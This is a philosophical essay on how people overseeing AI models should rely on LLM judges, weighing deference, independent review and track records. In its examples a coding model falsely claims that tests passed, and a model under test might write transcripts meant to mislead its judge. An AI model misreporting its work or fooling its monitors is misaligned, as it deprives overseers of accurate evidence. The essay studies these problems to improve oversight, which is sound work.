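When such thinking succeeds, it brings understanding. Matheson's example is Dana, a logic student whose professor has told her that a certain rule never leads from a truth to a falsehood. She believes the professor and probably knows that the rule is sound. After more thought, she sees that the two forms of statement the rule connects are logically equivalent, and now she grasps why what she already believed is true. Matheson quotes Zagzebski's view that we "can only get understanding on our own", although a good teacher can help.

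The same difference can arise with an audit. Suppose a coding model fails because an LLM judge found that it had lied about its work in 40 of 1,000 transcripts. Omar, the Overseer who relies on the judge's score, knows only that the model failed, so he can only send it back. Ruth, who reads transcripts herself, notices that none of the 40 contains any test results, apparently because the testing software had crashed. Each time, the model claimed that the tests had passed. She then reads transcripts in which the tests ran and failed, and finds that the model reported those failures honestly. So the model seems to treat a missing result as a good one. Ruth can predict that it will do the same when other tools crash, propose a repair and design a test of whether the repair worked.

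Understanding also helps a person deal with defeaters. In another of Matheson's examples, Bill believes that butter is healthier than margarine because a reliable source told him so. He later hears that some studies were badly flawed, but he can't tell that this affects his belief because he doesn't know that his source relied on some of them. If the developer discovered that its logging software had sometimes lost test results, Omar would have the same trouble, but Ruth would see that the model might have received real results in the 40 cases and reported them honestly.

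Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, doubts that novices gain much in this way. He imagines two people who believe that human activity is causing dangerous climate change, one after doing her own research and the other because an expert told her. Both then hear that natural sources emit far more carbon dioxide than people do. The first can answer this only if she has already come across a good reply. The second can dismiss the point, because the scientific consensus is so strong that the experts have almost certainly taken it into account. This is convincing for climate change, but Omar would be wrong to dismiss the problem of lost test results in the same way, because he has only one judge's verdict to rely on and no reason to think that the judge allowed for them.

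Some philosophers also value seeing something for oneself, whether or not it helps with anything else. In *Preferring Non-Testimonial Belief is a Social Virtue*, Hazlett imagines a raffle whose winner can learn whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, is that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. The winner can hear the answer from a mathematician or take a serum that makes following the proof just as quick and easy. Hazlett expects many people to choose the serum. Matheson cites Duncan Pritchard, who argues that seeing a thing for oneself is a "strong cognitive achievement" and the ultimate goal of inquiry.

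That is a plausible account of what a mathematician wants. But an Overseer inquires in order to decide something, and Ruth could have ordered the same repair if a trustworthy colleague had described the pattern in the 40 transcripts. Having seen the pattern herself would matter mainly to her, unless she had reason to doubt the description.

### When thinking for oneself fails

Matheson also finds value in unsuccessful attempts. In one example, Carl reads books and papers on climate change, but he is weak at statistics and can't see how the data support the scientists' conclusion. He still believes it because the scientists agree. In another, Pam spends a summer studying what makes someone the same person over time. She is drawn to one answer, but philosophers are so divided on the question that she isn't justified in believing it.

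Both of them still come to understand the debate, including the possible positions and the considerations for and against each. They may happen to find the answer to some other question, or become more aware of their own limits, which Matheson counts as a step towards intellectual humility. He adds in a note that someone who understands a debate is better placed to identify the experts in it. An Overseer who struggles with 50 transcripts and can't decide whether the model meant to deceive still learns which cases are hard, and she can use that knowledge to write better instructions for a judge.

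Matheson acknowledges that thinking for oneself can lead a person away from the truth and can show a lack of trust. Someone who won't believe their partner has fed the dogs without seeing evidence wrongs the partner. An LLM judge probably can't be wronged in this way. Matheson also allows that, even between people, a serious decision can justify further inquiry, such as a second opinion before a major operation. The decision to release a powerful model seems at least as serious.

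### Understanding without judging

In *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, Finnur Dellsén agrees that understanding takes mental effort but denies that the value of understanding solves the puzzle. Thinking for oneself, in the sense that matters for the puzzle, means evaluating claims critically and making up one's mind on that basis, and a person can understand something without doing this. For example, to understand the rapid spread of COVID-19 in the spring of 2020, a student has to grasp how the facts fit together, such as how the rate of spread depends on the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people. But the student can learn this from a teacher without once asking whether the teacher is right.

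If this is right, Omar could understand the audit result without assessing any transcripts. The judge's report could explain the pattern of missing test results, and he could follow the explanation and use it to make the same predictions as Ruth. The value of understanding would then give Overseers a reason to demand explanations from AI assessors, but no reason to reach their own verdicts. Hazlett makes the related point that taking someone's word for an answer doesn't stop anyone from later asking why it is true.

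Dellsén's distinction seems sound, but Omar benefits only if the explanation is correct. A judge could produce a fluent account of a pattern that isn't there, and Omar would feel just as sure that he understood the failure. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett similarly warn that scientists who rely on AI tools may believe they understand more than they do. Scientists may also think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools, or they may mistakenly treat the tools as neutral. An Overseer makes the same mistake about breadth if she forgets that a clean audit covers only the scenarios the auditor tried.

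Levy is less worried by such illusions. People often can't explain things they believe they understand, a finding psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Levy argues that the illusion comes from a sensible habit of leaving knowledge with others, so that people feel they understand something because they have access to somebody who does. This could partly answer Messeri and Crockett, since an illusion does less harm when people can turn to someone who really understands. But when the only explanation comes from an AI assessor, perhaps nobody does. Omar could check his own understanding by using the explanation to predict what the model will do in new cases and then running those cases.

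### Ten reviewers and one assessor

Hazlett and Dellsén both argue that people should think for themselves mainly for the sake of others. Hazlett imagines a villain who will free a group of hostages only if they correctly answer a hard arithmetic problem. The hostages are all fairly good at arithmetic, and they do better to work separately and compare answers than to rely on one person. But one hostage, Elinor, finds maths dull and copies her neighbour's answer. Her answer is as likely to be right as her neighbour's, but the group has lost a check on its work.

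Hazlett argues that citizens of a democracy, who settle important questions by voting, have a reason to prefer beliefs they haven't simply taken from other voters. The argument is based on Condorcet's jury theorem. If a question has a correct answer, each voter is more likely than not to be right, and the votes don't influence one another, then the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. For example, if eleven people are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. If ten of them copy the eleventh, that figure falls to 70%.

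Dellsén argues that experts owe it to others to make up their own minds, while laypeople can rely on the resulting consensus. About 97% of climate scientists agree that human activity has contributed to global warming. If nearly all of them had simply deferred to a few powerful colleagues, their agreement would give the public no more reason to believe the claim than the word of those few. The consensus deserves trust largely because so many scientists have evaluated the claim for themselves.

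Now suppose that ten reviewers all tell an Overseer that a model is safe. Beforehand, she thought it equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The reviewers had access to an LLM judge that passes 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. Each reviewer working alone is less accurate and passes 80% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. The value of their agreement depends on how they used the judge:

| How the ten reviewers worked | Chance that all ten pass a safe model | Chance that all ten pass an unsafe model | Ratio |
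|---|---|---|---|
| All adopted the judge's verdict | 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 |
| Each had an even chance of adopting it, and otherwise worked alone | 31% | 0.06% | about 520 to 1 |
| All worked alone | 11% | 0.00001% | about 1 million to 1 |

If all ten reviewers adopted the judge's verdict, the Overseer would have only the judge's evidence. Reviewers who worked alone would seldom be unanimous, but if six of them passed the model and four failed it, the evidence would favour safety by 16 to 1. That is stronger evidence than the Overseer would get from ten people repeating the judge's verdict, even though the judge is more accurate than any one of the reviewers.

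The last row of the table assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, which is unrealistic. The reviewers would probably read the same transcripts, and an audit that left out an important scenario could mislead them all, so the true ratio would be far below a million to one. Ten different LLM judges would have the same problem if models tend to make the same mistakes.

Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, gives a general proof that agreement is better evidence when experts are more autonomous. He measures a group's dependence by dividing the probability that all its members accept a claim by the product of their individual probabilities of accepting it. He then compares two groups whose members have the same individual probabilities of accepting the claim, and which are equally likely to agree on it if it is true. The more dependent group agrees more often overall,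 so its extra agreements must come when the claim is false, which makes its agreement weaker evidence.

The two groups would rarely be equally likely to agree on a true claim. In the table, the figures for a safe model are 90% and 11%. Dellsén shows that the result still holds if the difference in dependence is large enough. The difference is large enough here, since his measure is 512 for the reviewers who copied the judge and about 55 for those who worked alone.

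But 55 is a strange score for reviewers who never influenced one another, since full independence should give 1. They score so high because they were all responding, fairly accurately, to the same model. Ten infallible reviewers who had never met would score 512, the same as the ten who copied. So the measure can't distinguish reviewers who copy from reviewers who are all accurate. Wright, in *Value of independence between experts*, rejects Dellsén's result altogether. The case of the ten reviewers doesn't depend on that result, because the ratios in the table follow from the assumed error rates.

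A reviewer who learns what an accurate judge concluded ought to take it into account when deciding what to believe, but she can still report an independent opinion. Dellsén gives the example of a doctor asked for a second opinion. She can set the first doctor's diagnosis aside and report what the symptoms and tests suggest to her, whatever she believes once she has considered everything. A reviewer can likewise report what the transcripts suggest to her, even if she privately thinks the judge is more likely to be right. Dellsén can therefore accept Zagzebski's argument about what people should believe and still ask experts for independent opinions.

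Hazlett mentions a possible exception from the philosopher David Estlund. The jury theorem requires voters to be independent of one another, but they may defer to someone who has no vote, as long as they don't do so blindly. Voters who defer to an adviser must be more likely to be right than the adviser is. An LLM judge that isn't on the panel could be such an adviser. The exception would cover reviewers who correct some of the judge's mistakes without adding as many of their own. It wouldn't cover the ten who copied the judge, because they were wrong whenever it was.

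### Managing reliance well

Levy thinks that philosophers shouldn't hold up intellectual autonomy as an ideal. He imagines a planet where philosophers praise a virtue they call "shouting down", which they say consists in refusing to listen to the right people at the right time. He considers "intellectual autonomy" almost as bad a name for a virtue that people mostly exercise by thinking with others or deferring to them, and he worries that it lends support to conspiracy theorists who tell people to do their own research. He proposes intellectual interdependence instead. An interdependent person consults others and contributes what she knows. When she defers, she does so intelligently, considering signs of competence, whether others agree, and the values of the person she is relying on.

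Levy concedes that autonomy might have one advantage, since people who see themselves as thinking with others might give in too easily or withhold information that conflicts with the group's view. He replies that institutions can protect dissent. Anonymous peer review, for instance, frees critics from social pressure, and he regards it as a way of thinking together. Levy and Dellsén could therefore both approve of a panel whose members write separate reports before they discuss the model. But Levy's signs of good testimony are harder to use with an LLM judge, because an audit often has to establish whether an AI system has acceptable values in the first place.

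In a later book, Matheson himself argues that it is often fine, and often best, not to think for oneself. He still holds that thinking for oneself can be valuable, but denies that its benefits are enough to require it. He also answers the charges that people who rely on others free-ride and leave themselves open to error and manipulation. His argument is persuasive for most people and most questions, but it has the same limit as Ahlstrom-Vij's defence of outsourcing, because the Overseer is often the person everyone else relies on to do the checking.

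Matheson, in *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, describes two people who misjudge when to rely on others. The Maverick takes nobody's word for anything, so he knows very little and holds many mistaken beliefs that others could have corrected. The Codependent leaves nearly every question to other people, including whom to ask. A person with the virtue of epistemic autonomy falls between them. She judges well when to rely on her own thinking and when to rely on other people's, conducts her inquiries accordingly, and does so because she cares about the truth.

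A Maverick among Overseers would reject all AI assessors and try to read every transcript herself. A Codependent would accept an LLM judge's verdict and let another model choose the judge and vouch for it. Ines, who labelled a sample before trusting the judge with the rest, is close to the middle position, as long as she changes the arrangement if the judge proves worse than she thought.

This describes a good Overseer but doesn't specify how many transcripts she should read. Levy notes that Heather Battaly, who has written on the same virtue, worries that appeals to good judgement can seem designed to solve every problem by magic. The middle position is useful only when combined with facts about the judge's accuracy and the harm a mistake would do.

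### What an Overseer needs

If an Overseer only has to decide whether to release a model, and the judge's verdict is correct, Omar will do as well as Ruth without understanding the result. But most Overseers have more to decide. They may have to choose a repair, restrict how customers use the model, or work out whether an old verdict still applies after an update. For these decisions, somebody has to understand why the model behaved as it did. If a company's board or a government agency is deciding, that person could be a member of staff, as long as the decision-makers can question them. An AI assessor can also explain the behaviour, but then somebody has to test the explanation.

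An Overseer also needs some of what Carl and Pam gained. She can't choose a good assessor or write good instructions for it unless she knows what makes the cases hard. Humility is useful to her if it leads her to ask for help. Seeing for herself why a model failed is good mainly for her, as Byerly's achievements are for Byerly.

Independence, by contrast, mostly benefits people who rely on someone else's opinion. An Overseer gains more from having independent reviewers than from being independent herself, unless others are counting her opinion as separate evidence. A regulator might count a developer's review and an outside evaluator's review as two findings, but if both adopted the verdict of the same LLM judge, the regulator has only one. To know how much their agreement is worth, the regulator has to ask which assessor each reviewer consulted and whether the reviewers wrote down their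 own verdicts first.

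## Whether to defer to an AI assessor

An Overseer who writes down her own verdict on a model may later learn that an LLM judge disagrees. She could drop her own reasons and adopt the judge's verdict, or treat it as one more piece of evidence. Philosophers have long debated the same choice about human experts' verdicts. Whether their arguments also apply to AI assessors depends on what kind of source an AI assessor is.

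### Instrument, testifier or authority

People rely on a thermometer because somebody has calibrated it, and on a witness because they believe the witness knows the facts and is honest. An LLM judge resembles both. Anyone can compare its judgments with known answers, but it also gives reasons, and a user can ask it for more.

On most philosophical accounts, an AI assessor can't testify. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) explains that testimony usually requires an intention to communicate, which is a mental state, and assumes that today's AI systems have no mental states. Philosophers normally define an epistemic authority as someone who can inform others through testimony because of superior knowledge or ability, so an AI system that can't testify couldn't be an authority either.

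The philosopher Rico Hauswald redefines authority. On Bell's reading, he counts anything as an authority if it indicates whether a claim is true strongly enough that a person ought to believe what it indicates. An accurate AI system would then qualify even without beliefs or intentions. Bell objects that a tree would also qualify, because its rings indicate its age, and that the definition therefore reduces authority to mere reliability.

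Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adopts a more demanding definition from Christoph Jäger. A source is an authority for a person, in a given field and at a given time, if it is much better placed than she is to reach some goal, such as true belief, and she correctly believes that it can and will help her reach it. Lange thinks some AI systems plausibly meet this definition and calls them artificial epistemic authorities. Because the definition is relative to the person, the same AI judge could be an authority for an Overseer who has just started reading transcripts but not for a colleague who reads them better than it does.

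Other philosophers grant AI systems less authority. In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario, Facchini and Termine conclude that AI systems can't be experts and can hold only a weak authority in certain contexts, according to a summary from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine in Zurich. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026), Majszak and Sartori reply to a critic of the comparison between AI systems and experts. They say the comparison was meant to show only that AI systems can be sources of authority and trust, not to prove that they are experts. They add that the same thing might be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

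Bell doubts that better definitions will help anyone choose between two AI systems in an unfamiliar field. He suggests treating an AI system like a human testifier, unless the two differ in a way that affects the question. People choose between human experts by looking at their past accuracy, their possible biases and whether other experts agree with them, all of which also bears on whether an AI system is right. The approach is a sensible start for an Overseer, but some of the differences Bell lists matter a great deal for AI assessors. For example, outsiders can hack an AI system, and an AI system can't be sincere. Honesty could keep a human auditor careful when nobody is checking, so an Overseer has reason to ask whether the auditor is honest, but that question doesn't apply to an LLM judge.

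### Relying without trusting

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, thinks this difference undermines something science depends on. She follows a common distinction, which goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier, between trust, which can be betrayed, and reliance, which can only be disappointed. A broken thermometer can disappoint the person who relied on it but can't betray them, because it isn't responsible for what it does.

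Koskinen argues that scientists have to trust one another in this moral sense because they depend on work they can't check. Each of Hardwig's 99 physicists had to assume that the others had followed the accepted procedures, reported honestly, and made acceptable value judgements. Researchers make such judgements constantly, because they have to trade off one kind of risk against another. Anyone assessing a model does the same when deciding how to treat doubtful transcripts, since the choice is between more false alarms and more missed violations.

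Scientists also use instruments they don't understand. Koskinen says this is acceptable as long as somebody understands the instrument, takes responsibility for it and deserves trust. People who cross a bridge, for example, trust the engineers, not the bridge. But many AI systems have what the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls essential epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to a person who doesn't know everything relevant about how it works, and essentially opaque if no human being could know this, because the computations are too fast and complex. In that case the developers can't fully explain the system either, and nobody can take full, informed responsibility for how it reaches its results. Scientists then depend on the system as they previously depended only on people, but they can't trust it in the same way.

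An Overseer might herself take responsibility for the judge, as if the two were a single agent. Koskinen considers this option for scientists. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard accept that an instrument can become part of a person's thinking, but only if the person can respond when something goes wrong. Koskinen says a scientist would probably notice if an image classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but might not notice a subtler mistake. Andy Clark drops the requirement, since people don't monitor their own memories either. Koskinen replies that historians don't accept recollections without question. Koskinen adds that a scientist who uses an ordinary instrument without thinking can still stop and explain how it works, or turn to someone who can, but nobody can explain how an essentially opaque system works.

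Koskinen argues that scientists must justify their claims in a way others can examine, and that science doesn't accept a claim because of what went on in a scientist's head. This is her answer to the objection that it's unfair to demand more of machines when human minds are opaque too. For the same reason, she agrees with Eamon Duede that opacity does no harm when researchers use an AI system only to suggest hypotheses, which they then justify without it.

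A judge's opacity is a much bigger problem when its verdict allows a release than when it stops one. If a judge flags a transcript and quotes the passage in which the model lied, anyone can read the passage and see whether the judge was right, without knowing how the judge found it. A pass comes with no passage to check, so the Overseer still depends on the judge for every transcript it clears.

### A good record without insight into the mechanism

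Juan Durán and Nico Formanek would say that the Overseer doesn't need to see inside the judge. As Koskinen explains, they argue that scientists may rely on an opaque simulation if they can show that it consistently produces reliable results. The methods for checking the simulation don't have to be opaque. Durán and Formanek call their view computational reliabilism, and they name four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge.

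All four kinds of evidence have counterparts for an LLM judge. Its developers can test whether the software counts the verdicts correctly, and compare the verdicts with ground truth. They can change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two answers, and see whether the verdict changes. Lange mentions that LLMs' answers to multiple-choice questions depend on where the options appear. The developers can also keep a list of the judge's past failures and ask people who know the subject whether its verdicts make sense. Durán and Formanek require the sources of this evidence to be reliable themselves, so poor labels would not justify trusting a judge, however closely its verdicts matched them.

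Koskinen accepts that this describes how scientists work, but objects that it replaces trust with reliance and leaves out responsibility. The reliabilists seem to have the better case about what an Overseer should believe. A patient can reasonably believe a blood test that no one in the clinic could explain, if it has been right often enough. Responsibility still matters, but people can take responsibility for testing a judge, choosing where to use it and stopping its use when it fails, without knowing how it reaches each verdict. Marchal and colleagues similarly base trust in AI systems on properties that people can verify, including demonstrated competence. Koskinen would probably call that reliance, but it may be all that an Overseer needs from a machine, provided that she can still hold its developers to account.

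But a record covers only the kinds of case that went into it. Koskinen's toaster comes from an experiment by Tom Brown and colleagues (2018), who designed a small, round, psychedelic-looking patch that anyone could print and show to a camera. Image classifiers then reported a toaster, whatever the lighting, the angle or the other objects in the picture. The researchers thought the patch was more conspicuous to the classifiers than real objects are, but exactly why it worked isn't clear. Nobody could have predicted this from a long record of success on ordinary photographs. An LLM judge could likewise do well on thousands of ordinary transcripts and fail on one whose wording happens to mislead it, or which the model under test wrote to mislead it. Some understanding of the mechanism would help the Overseer predict such failures, which she otherwise has to look for by testing.

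### Preemption and the track-record argument

Suppose the record is good and the case is ordinary. Zagzebski, who rejected self-reliance as an ideal, thinks an authority's belief should then preempt a person's own reasons. The belief gives the person a reason that replaces her other reasons on the question instead of adding to them. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) explains that Zagzebski adapted this idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. An Overseer who follows this advice can still think about the transcripts to understand them, but her own conclusions no longer count towards what she believes about the verdict.

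Defenders of preemption disagree about how far it extends. *Facing Epistemic Authorities* (2021) concludes that people should typically defer to experts without using any of their own reasons on the subject. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a narrower version that allows rational disagreement with an authority in a limited range of cases. Lange uses the name AI Preemptionism for the view that the output of a recognised artificial authority should replace the user's independent reasons.

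The main support for all these versions is the track-record argument, which runs as follows for an Overseer:

1. The judge reaches the correct verdict more often than she does.
2. If she gives weight to her own reasons, she will sometimes depart from the judge's verdict.
3. When she departs from it, she will be wrong more often than right.
4. So she will be right most often if she replaces her own reasons with the judge's verdict.

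Suppose an AI judge is right 90% of the time, a person using it is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If she always follows the judge, she will be right 90% of the time. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, her accuracy falls to 80%, and if she always follows her own view, it falls to 70%. Any mix of these policies is less accurate than always following the judge.

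Lange thinks the argument is especially appealing for AI systems because they don't get tired, some are free of human biases, and they can improve faster than a person. He adds that they work without social or economic pressure, which might reduce conflicts of interest. That last advantage is doubtful for AI assessors, because the company that chose the assessor and wrote its instructions often gains from a favourable verdict, even if the assessor does not.

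The argument's second and third steps are also open to objections that matter in practice. The second is too hasty, because an Overseer can give her own reasons some weight by becoming less sure of the judge's verdict, without ever departing from it. The third may be true on average but false for a kind of case that she can recognise.

### Three objections that Lange thinks grow stronger for AI

*Uncritical deference.* A less expert person may know something relevant that an authority has missed. With an AI system, Lange argues, people are more likely to assume that it has already taken everything into account, because it generally performs so well and they can't see what it considered. In the study of bank agents, for example, an employee who knew that the judges' first instructions left out the identity check would have had a good reason to question their verdicts. She would have disregarded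 that reason if she had assumed that the judges had already accounted for the check.

*Entrenchment.* Jennifer Lackey objects that preemption can trap people in irrational communities, because someone who trusts a bad authority must let its judgment replace the reasons that might have led her to question it. Lange thinks AI systems make this worse because they can shape what people see without their noticing, and because they lack signs of failure such as hesitation or self-doubt. LLM judges don't quite fit the second point, since they can express doubt and write out their reasoning. But a fluent explanation may not show how the judge reached its verdict, so it is a poor guide to whether something went wrong. Lange's first point applies more directly. An Overseer who reads only the transcripts a bad judge flags could go on trusting it for years, because the judge selects her evidence about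 it.

*Loss of one's own basis for belief.* People who preempt give up their own grounds for a belief and adopt the authority's conclusion. If the authority is a human expert, they can usually reconstruct the expert's reasoning because they share enough background. Lange's example is a doctor who defers to an AI system's diagnosis without knowing which features it weighed most heavily. If she then stops thinking about her own medical reasons, she depends on the system without understanding the diagnosis. A preemptionist can fairly answer that she can defer and still think the case through, as Matheson's Luna does. But doing so requires the time and motivation to keep thinking about cases whose outcome she can't affect, which many people wouldn't have.

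None of these objections proves that deferring makes a person less accurate on average. The first two show how an Overseer could be mistaken about the judge's accuracy and not find out, and the third is not about accuracy. A preemptionist can therefore accept much of what Lange says and insist on better evidence before calling any system an authority.

### Lange's total evidence view

Lange concludes that an AI system's output should be a contributory reason, which a person combines with her own reasons. This is the total evidence view, and other philosophers had already defended it for human authorities. He also gives a procedure. A person should withhold or reconsider her deference on any of four grounds, and otherwise defer:

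1. *Domain mismatch.* The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
2. *Signs of bias or error.* There is evidence that the system is systematically biased or keeps making certain mistakes.
3. *Conflicting authority.* A human or artificial authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
4. *New evidence.* The person has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

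An Overseer would have the first ground if developers had tested a judge on short conversations and she wanted a verdict on a coding agent's week-long log. She would have the second if the judge regularly excused misbehaviour whenever the model had described its surroundings as a simulation. She would have the third if a specialist whose record matches the judge's read the same log and disagreed, and the fourth if she knew that the logging software had failed during the test.

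Lange says few current AI systems will easily qualify for default deference. To qualify, a system would have to show sustained accuracy, allow continuing checks on its reliability and give users a way to detect the four grounds. He thinks some narrow medical imaging systems come close. LLM judges probably vary in the same way. One that checks whether an agent read a forbidden file has a narrow task and can build up a clear track record, unlike one that decides whether a whole model is safe.

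Lange's view also explains why people should stay involved even if nobody cares about their autonomy, since someone has to notice when one of the four grounds applies. He counts this as an epistemic case for human oversight, separate from moral arguments about responsibility. His view also means that a person who refuses to defer to an unproven system may be reasoning well and not just resisting new technology.

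But the procedure is closer to preemption than the general view behind it is. If none of the four grounds applies, the person defers, and Lange doesn't say how the person's own reasons then contribute. Preemptionists can also accept that a person shouldn't defer to a system outside its field or to one that keeps making mistakes. The two positions differ most clearly when a less reliable person has looked at the same evidence as the judge and simply disagrees.

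### A judge right 90% of the time and a person right 70%

Take 1,000 yes/no questions about whether a model broke a rule. Half of the correct answers are yes and half are no. The judge is right 90% of the time on both kinds of question, the Overseer is right 70% of the time on both, and their errors are independent. They would then agree on 660 questions and differ on 340:

| | Judge right | Judge wrong | Total | Chance that the judge is right |
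|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer agrees with the judge | 630 | 30 | 660 | about 95% |
| Overseer disagrees with the judge | 270 | 70 | 340 | about 79% |

When the Overseer and the judge differ, the judge is still more likely to be right, so her view never reverses the verdict. Preemption and the total evidence view therefore give the same answer on each question, and both are right 90% of the time. The track-record argument is correct that she can't improve on this by overruling the judge.

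Yet her view separates the judge's stronger verdicts from its weaker ones. Of the judge's 100 mistakes, 70 are among the 340 disagreements, whereas a random set of 340 questions would contain only about 34. If someone who never made mistakes rechecked the disagreements, overall accuracy would rise from 90% to 97%. A fallible third reader would also help if her errors were independent too and she was right on more than about 79% of these questions. Another reader with the Overseer's 70% accuracy wouldn't be enough to overturn the judge. Three such readers, counting the Overseer, would narrowly outweigh the judge if they all opposed it independently.

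Preemption discards this information. An Overseer who replaces her own reasons with the verdict has the same 90% confidence in all 1,000 answers. She doesn't know which 340 to recheck, and she may make worse decisions even if nobody rechecks anything. Suppose releasing an unsafe model does five times as much harm as holding back a safe one. She should then release a model only if it has more than about an 83% chance of being safe. With preemption, she would release every model the judge passes. If she also counted her own view, she would release only the models they both pass. She would hold back those that only the judge passes because, although the judge is probably right about them, they have only a 79% chance of being safe.

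A preemptionist could let her use disagreements to choose which cases to recheck, while requiring her to believe the judge. But a disagreement is a reason to recheck only because it makes the judge less likely to be right. Once she accepts that, her own view of the question affects how strongly she believes the verdict.

Lange's procedure has the same problem. At 70%, the Overseer isn't an authority of comparable reliability, and she has no new evidence because she has read the same transcripts. One disagreement isn't a sign of systematic bias. None of the four grounds applies, so the procedure tells her to defer, although Lange's broader view says that her reasons should count. Adding a rule that she should lower her confidence whenever she disagrees would remove the conflict.

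She could even overrule the judge on some questions if she knew when to rely on her own view. Suppose she feels sure on 400 of the 1,000 questions and is right on 95% of those, but on only about 53% of the rest. Her overall accuracy is still 70%. If the judge is right 90% of the time on both groups, she should follow her own view when she feels sure and the judge's when she doesn't, which would make her right on 920 questions. This works only if her confidence is a good guide to her accuracy, which she would have to test against ground truth.

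The assumption that yes and no are equally likely also matters. Suppose that only one transcript in 100 contains a violation, and that the judge catches 90% of violations and clears 90% of clean transcripts. It is still right 90% of the time, but about 11 in every 12 of its flags are false alarms. An Overseer who knows how rare violations are should investigate a flag rather than simply believe it. Someone who passed every transcript without reading it would be right 99% of the time, more often than the judge. So an overall track record isn't enough to show who deserves deference, and the Overseer also has to know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake.

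### Whether the view needs the skill that deference erodes

All the benefits of combining verdicts depend on the Overseer being better than chance. If she lets the judge do most of the work and becomes less accurate, her disagreements become more frequent and less useful:

| Overseer's accuracy | Disagreements per 1,000 questions | Judge's mistakes among them | Chance that the judge is right when they differ |
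|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 260 | 80 | 69% |
| 70% | 340 | 70 | 79% |
| 60% | 420 | 60 | 86% |
| 50% | 500 | 50 | 90% |

At 50%, her own judgment is no better than a coin toss for deciding which verdicts to recheck. She may also fail to notice the decline, because as long as she follows the judge on every question, her final answers will be right 90% of the time whether her own accuracy is 80% or 50%. The loss shows up only in the judge's mistakes that she would once have found by rechecking and now misses.

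Lange recognises the danger that experts will lose their skills, and argues that his view reduces it because people have to stay active to look for reasons not to defer, which keeps them competent. But this argument shows only that they ought to stay active. Someone who defers by default, and seldom finds a reason not to, gets little practice. A person who has already lost the skill may also find no reasons for doubt because she can no longer recognise them.

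The four grounds differ in how much skill they require. If the developer has published the judge's test conditions, an Overseer can often find a domain mismatch by comparing them with her own case. To respond to a conflicting authority, she only needs to know that someone with a comparable record disagrees. To find signs of bias or error, someone has to label transcripts correctly, but that person may be a colleague. Using new evidence takes the most skill, because she has to know what bears on the verdict and what the judge probably missed.

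Other people can therefore do part of this work. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) discusses a related tension between using evidence to identify an authority and believing something on its authority, and considers how experts and laypeople can divide the labour. An Overseer can judge whether an assessor has a good record without being able to assess every transcript. But if everyone who might have supplied the ground truth also defers by default, nobody is left to establish that record. The total evidence view requires some people, though not everyone who defers, to keep the skill that deference may erode.

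A principle of epistemic heed offers one way to preserve the value of judging for oneself. Its defenders developed it for an imagined superintelligence, an AI system that greatly surpasses people at nearly every kind of thinking and that they assume is perfect. They hold that people should exercise their own reason as much as possible while paying careful attention to the system's opinion. A person first reaches her own judgement and tries to understand the reasons behind the system's. She then compares the two and leans towards the system's judgement where its superiority is evident. If the judgements differ, she can look for the cause of her mistake and learn from it.

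An obvious objection to judging for oneself first is that it can't improve on the verdict of a perfect AI assessor, so the extra work seems wasted. Defenders answer that saving effort isn't the only aim, just as people sometimes walk when driving would be quicker. This answer is good where thinking is worthwhile for its own sake, but weak where the delay would harm somebody else.

Heeding has a more practical advantage when the judge is imperfect. An Overseer who reaches her own verdicts first can see where she and the judge disagree, which is where the judge is most likely to be wrong. She also gets the practice that keeps those disagreements informative. She can't do this for 481 million transcripts, but she could do it for a random sample every month, recording her verdict before she opens the judge's and sending the disagreements to somebody more accurate than either of them. That person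 should also check some of the agreements, since the Overseer and the judge can both be wrong.

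## Circular support when one AI system vouches for another

An LLM judge deserves belief only if someone has established that it has a good record. If a second LLM does this by grading the judge's verdicts, the Overseer needs to know how good the second LLM is, and using a third to grade the second raises the same question. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) argues in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* that such chains of monitors have no end when nobody knows the correct answers or wants to take the graders on trust.

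An Overseer can't run infinitely many models, so in practice her chain of assessments either stops at something she accepts on other grounds, such as a set of cases with known answers, or returns to a model already in the chain. The smallest such loop is a single model that grades itself.

### A model that grades its own answers

Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions, and its developer then asks it whether each answer is correct. The model draws on the same information both times, so it marks all 100 correct. The developer concludes that the model is reliable.

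This reasoning is epistemically circular, because it supports the reliability of a source with evidence from that source. The term comes from the philosopher William Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), a paper on how anyone could show that the senses are reliable. To check someone's report of a goldfinch outside the window, another person has to look for the bird, look at a photograph of it, or look at the output of an instrument that has scanned the photograph. Someone still has to use their senses at the end, however many instruments are added.

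Alston distinguishes this from the cruder mistake of listing the conclusion among the premises. The developer's premises are 100 statements of the form "the model gave this answer, and the answer is correct", and none of them mentions reliability. But his only evidence that the answers are correct comes from the model, so he has to treat the model as reliable before he can use these premises.

Alston nevertheless thinks that a circular argument can justify its conclusion. Suppose a belief based on sense experience is justified as long as nothing counts against it, even if the believer hasn't first shown that the senses are reliable. Then a person can use many justified beliefs about goldfinches and trees to argue that the senses are reliable. The argument can't persuade anyone who doubts the senses, because that person will doubt the premises too.

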